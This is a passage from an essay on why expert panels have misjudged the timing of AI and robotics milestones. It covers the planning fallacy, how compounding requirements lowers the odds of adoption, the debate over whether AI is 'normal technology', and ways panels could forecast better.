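Desirability bias could help explain the early dates for driverless cars and household robots, which could mean fewer deaths and less housework. It could also have encouraged AI100's 2016 panel to dismiss dangerous superhuman machines so quickly. But many AI researchers would have been delighted by a machine that could prove theorems, and they still expected it decades later than it came.

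Their forecasts about their own work fit the explanation better. In 2016 they expected AI researchers to be among the last people machines could replace, which may have been partly wishful thinking. They also knew the difficulties of their own job better than those of other jobs, which would have led them to the same forecast.

### Employers, funders and borrowed figures

Tichy's business experts were the most optimistic about whether innovations would be realised, how novel they were, and whether their country could lead in selling them, as one would expect if people overrate work in which they have a stake. Several members of AI100's 2016 panel had such a stake, but without individual forecasts nobody can check whether they made the report more optimistic. Rodney Brooks, who had built robots commercially, later predicted that driverless taxis would arrive later than they did.

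Forecasters may also want to please whoever pays for research. Britain started its Technology Foresight Programme in 1994 to link public spending on science more closely to wealth creation, according to POST, Parliament's office for science and technology. A scientist who told such a programme that their field would produce nothing useful for 30 years might hurt their own chances of getting another grant.

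Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested explanations of this kind on transport projects, whose planners often get costs and demand badly wrong. *From Nobel Prize to project management* divides the explanations into technical, psychological and political ones, which should produce different patterns of error. Poor data can lead to errors in either direction, while planners who exaggerate to win approval should mostly err in their project's favor.

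Forecasts of AI have been too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, so exaggeration can't explain all their errors. It is a more plausible explanation for the failed promises about cars on Brooks's list, which were all too optimistic. AI100 had less need to exaggerate because it has a permanent endowment.

Borrowed figures can also cause errors in either direction. The 2020 date that AI100's panel took from Business Insider was too early, while an outdated revenue figure probably made AI Digest's forecasts too low. Anchoring on these figures may explain individual mistakes, but it doesn't explain why robots repeatedly arrive later than panels forecast.

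### The inside view

Kahneman describes a mistake of his own in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked the members to write down privately how long it would take to finish a draft, and every answer was between 1.5 and 2.5 years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken 7 to 10 years.

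Fox had known this when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later, and no school ever used it. The story shows that an expert can know the relevant history and not use it. It doesn't prove that past cases always give the right date, since Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's comparison a fluke. Writing the estimates down privately, as in a Delphi survey, didn't help because everyone had left out the same information.

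AI100's 2016 panel also knew about earlier disappointments with home robots when it made its own hopeful forecast about them.

Psychologists call one form of this mistake the planning fallacy, the belief that one's own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students expected to take 33.9 days, but those who finished during the study took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by their best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as possible.

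Students who gave later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. In 2016, AI researchers did much worse at predicting the order of their milestones. The planning fallacy can explain why a whole set of dates is too early, but not why the dates are in the wrong order.

It may also apply only weakly to panels, since most members are forecasting other people's work. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish a task, the observers guessed too late. Brooks's dates for driverless taxis fit this finding, since he was an observer who worked on other kinds of robot, but he is only one person.

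People who plan together may be even more optimistic than people who plan alone. Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, describes two later studies in which Buehler's team found this among business students. But those groups were planning their own work, so the result applies best to panels whose members are building what they forecast.

### Five requirements at 80% each

Even a panel with no bias about any single obstacle can be too optimistic about the result. Suppose a city will have driverless buses by 2030 only if five things happen:

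- the software can cope with the local weather
- the buses are cheap enough
- the regulator approves them
- an insurer covers them
- passengers are willing to ride

If each is 80% likely and they are independent of one another, the chance that all five happen is

0.8⁵ = 0.328

or about 33%. A panel that discusses the five in turn will agree that each is likely. It could easily go on to write that the buses are likely too, although they are twice as likely not to arrive. For the buses to have even odds, each requirement would need to be about 87% likely. If each had only even odds, the chance of all five would be 1 in 32.

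In practice, the requirements are probably correlated. A good safety record would reassure the regulator, the insurer and the passengers at the same time. Suppose that there is a 50% chance of generally favourable conditions, in which each requirement is 95% likely, and a 50% chance of unfavourable ones, in which each is 65% likely. Each requirement is still 80% likely overall, but the chance of all five is now

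½ × (0.95⁵ + 0.65⁵) = 0.445

or about 44%. If the five always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%. Correlation can also lower the chance, for example if the sensors that satisfy the regulator make the buses too expensive. In the most extreme case, exactly one requirement always fails, a different one each time. Each would still succeed 80% of the time, but the buses would never arrive.

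The calculation also goes wrong if people can avoid some of the requirements. Students could use free chatbots, for example, without waiting for schools to find money for AI.

This may be the best single explanation for the errors about deployment. A driverless bus has to meet every requirement on the list, while someone with a phone can start using a chatbot in a minute. The explanation doesn't cover errors about capability, such as forecast dates that were too early for laundry robots or too late for mathematics.

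### Why panels missed what was coming

Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, also found errors in both directions when they revisited an expert forecast of medical devices after five years. The experts had expected some things that didn't happen (false positives) and missed others that did (false negatives). The researchers concluded that the experts had not kept thinking in terms of functions, meaning what a technology has to do, regardless of how it does it.

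AI100's 2016 panel may have made a similar mistake when it assumed that each use of AI would need a separate system. If it had asked what tutoring, conversation and diagnosis had in common, it might have considered a single system that could do them all, though it would still have had no good way to predict when one would arrive.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one industry over five years. In *Expert biases in technology foresight*, Bonaccorsi and Fantoni (2020) called the study of such biases a new field and asked for more research.

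### Slow adoption and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that powerful technologies change society slowly even when they improve fast. They separate four stages: new capabilities, useful products, early adoption, and adaptation by organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in the first may take decades to have its full effect.

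In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish deployment (putting a capability into a product) from diffusion (how much people use it). They report that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

Safety concerns can delay applications further. A chess program can play itself millions of times in a few hours, but a driverless car has to learn partly on real roads, where mistakes can kill. Developers therefore have to expand testing gradually, which has taken more than two decades for driverless cars. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

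The argument fits driverless taxis and radiology software well, since both worked in some settings long before they became common. It fits household robots less well, because they still can't do most chores. It would also have been a poor guide to AI companies' revenue, which grew faster than forecasters expected.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor paid too much attention to the most cautious users. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Doctors and lawyers can use a chatbot without waiting for their employer to buy and install a system and train staff. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

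Narayanan and Kapoor cite a much lower figure from the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. This may not conflict with the higher figure, because "clinical decisions" could include much more than diagnosis. Even so, the two figures give very different impressions of how far AI had spread in medicine.

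The AI Futures Project also points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a machine need not always take decades. This is a good objection to the idea of a fixed limit on how fast machines can learn. But a machine that learned in a week would still have to drive many millions of miles on the road to show that it was safer than people.

The two sides disagree most about the future. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome most obstacles to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think those obstacles lie in laws and organisations, so better technology can't remove them. Past forecasts can't settle this, because no earlier technology could improve itself in that way.

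Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that adoption isn't always slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that an attacker can cause harm with AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A student who wants help with an essay doesn't have to wait either. Their argument is strongest where many people have to change how they work together.

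### The case for the panels

Failed forecasts are easier to remember than successful ones. Journalists still quote Hinton on radiologists, but hardly anyone quotes AI100's correct forecast that flying quadcopters would not become common transport. Most of the panel's forecasts outside transport have come true or are on course, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on the average pace of AI. A comparison of famous cases will probably include too many mistakes, so a fairer test would draw forecasts at random from many reports.

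Some forecasts also came with conditions, such as the AI100 panel's forecast about improving the health of millions. If the obstacles the panel named remain in 2030, scorers should set that forecast aside rather than mark it wrong. This defence is weaker for the forecast that self-driving cars would "soon be commonplace", because the panel attached no condition to it.

The fast adoption of chatbots is the strongest evidence that panels don't always expect adoption too soon. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that people have adopted AI faster than most technologies in history, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a popular chart of this growth compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use to people until their friends join, and with Netflix, which charged a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently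 took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users.

Later figures support both sides. By May 2026, 62% of people surveyed said they used generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Nearly 90% of those users, or more than half of everyone surveyed, used it every week, but only a quarter of users, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, used it every day. A panel that had assumed slow adoption of everything would have badly underestimated weekly use but might have been close on daily use.

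### What panels could do differently

Panels could start with a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and then adjust for what is different this time. The bias disappeared when Buehler and colleagues told participants to connect their past experience with the task ahead. Just remembering earlier delays may not be enough, because participants tended to blame them on unusual outside events.

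Choosing the right reference class is difficult. Forecasters can learn from six decades of disappointed hopes for household robots. For language models in 2021, the obvious comparison was earlier language software, which had also disappointed people for decades. That comparison would have supported the AI100 panel's caution, which turned out to be wrong. Reference classes are therefore safer for applications with a long and consistent record than for a new method that may perform differently from earlier ones.

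Asking about capability and deployment separately would also help. Hinton would then have had to give one date for when software would read scans better than people and another for when hospitals would need fewer radiologists. Following Narayanan's four stages, forecasters could also give dates for the first useful product and for regular use. Separate questions would not have corrected the dates forecast for mathematics, which were too late because forecasters misjudged capability itself.

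If panels gave probabilities, readers could check their arithmetic. A panel could estimate the chance that each requirement will be met and, separately, the chance of the whole result. If members gave five requirements 80% each and the result 75%, the chair could ask why they thought the five were so closely linked. Forecasts given as probabilities can still be wrong, as the superforecasters' 2.3% for the mathematics olympiad was, but readers can measure how wrong they were.

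Ecken and colleagues also propose a calculation that organisers can do after a survey to estimate how much desirability has affected the answers. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* warns that organisers have a lot of freedom in designing these surveys and that a clumsy design can cause serious bias.

Tichy recommends mixing people with different levels and types of knowledge and different employers, but panel members still need relevant knowledge. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate, even when they used structured reasoning. Predicting an experiment is different from predicting a technology, but the result suggests that a panel on medical AI would gain more from nurses and hospital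 managers than from a random sample of the public.

Finally, panels could plan when to score their own forecasts. Weather forecasters are unusually well calibrated because they find out every week whether they were right, according to *Overconfident Pessimism*, while people who forecast technology may wait five or thirty years. A panel writing about 2040 could include questions for 2028 and 2032, and name the data that will answer them. Bad scores on these questions would give the next panel an early warning, though good scores wouldn't prove that the forecasts for 2040 were right.

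Narayanan and Kapoor think better measurement of the present has to come before forecasting. A panel forecasting how many doctors will rely on AI in 2030 would need to decide whether to start from 12% or 76%.
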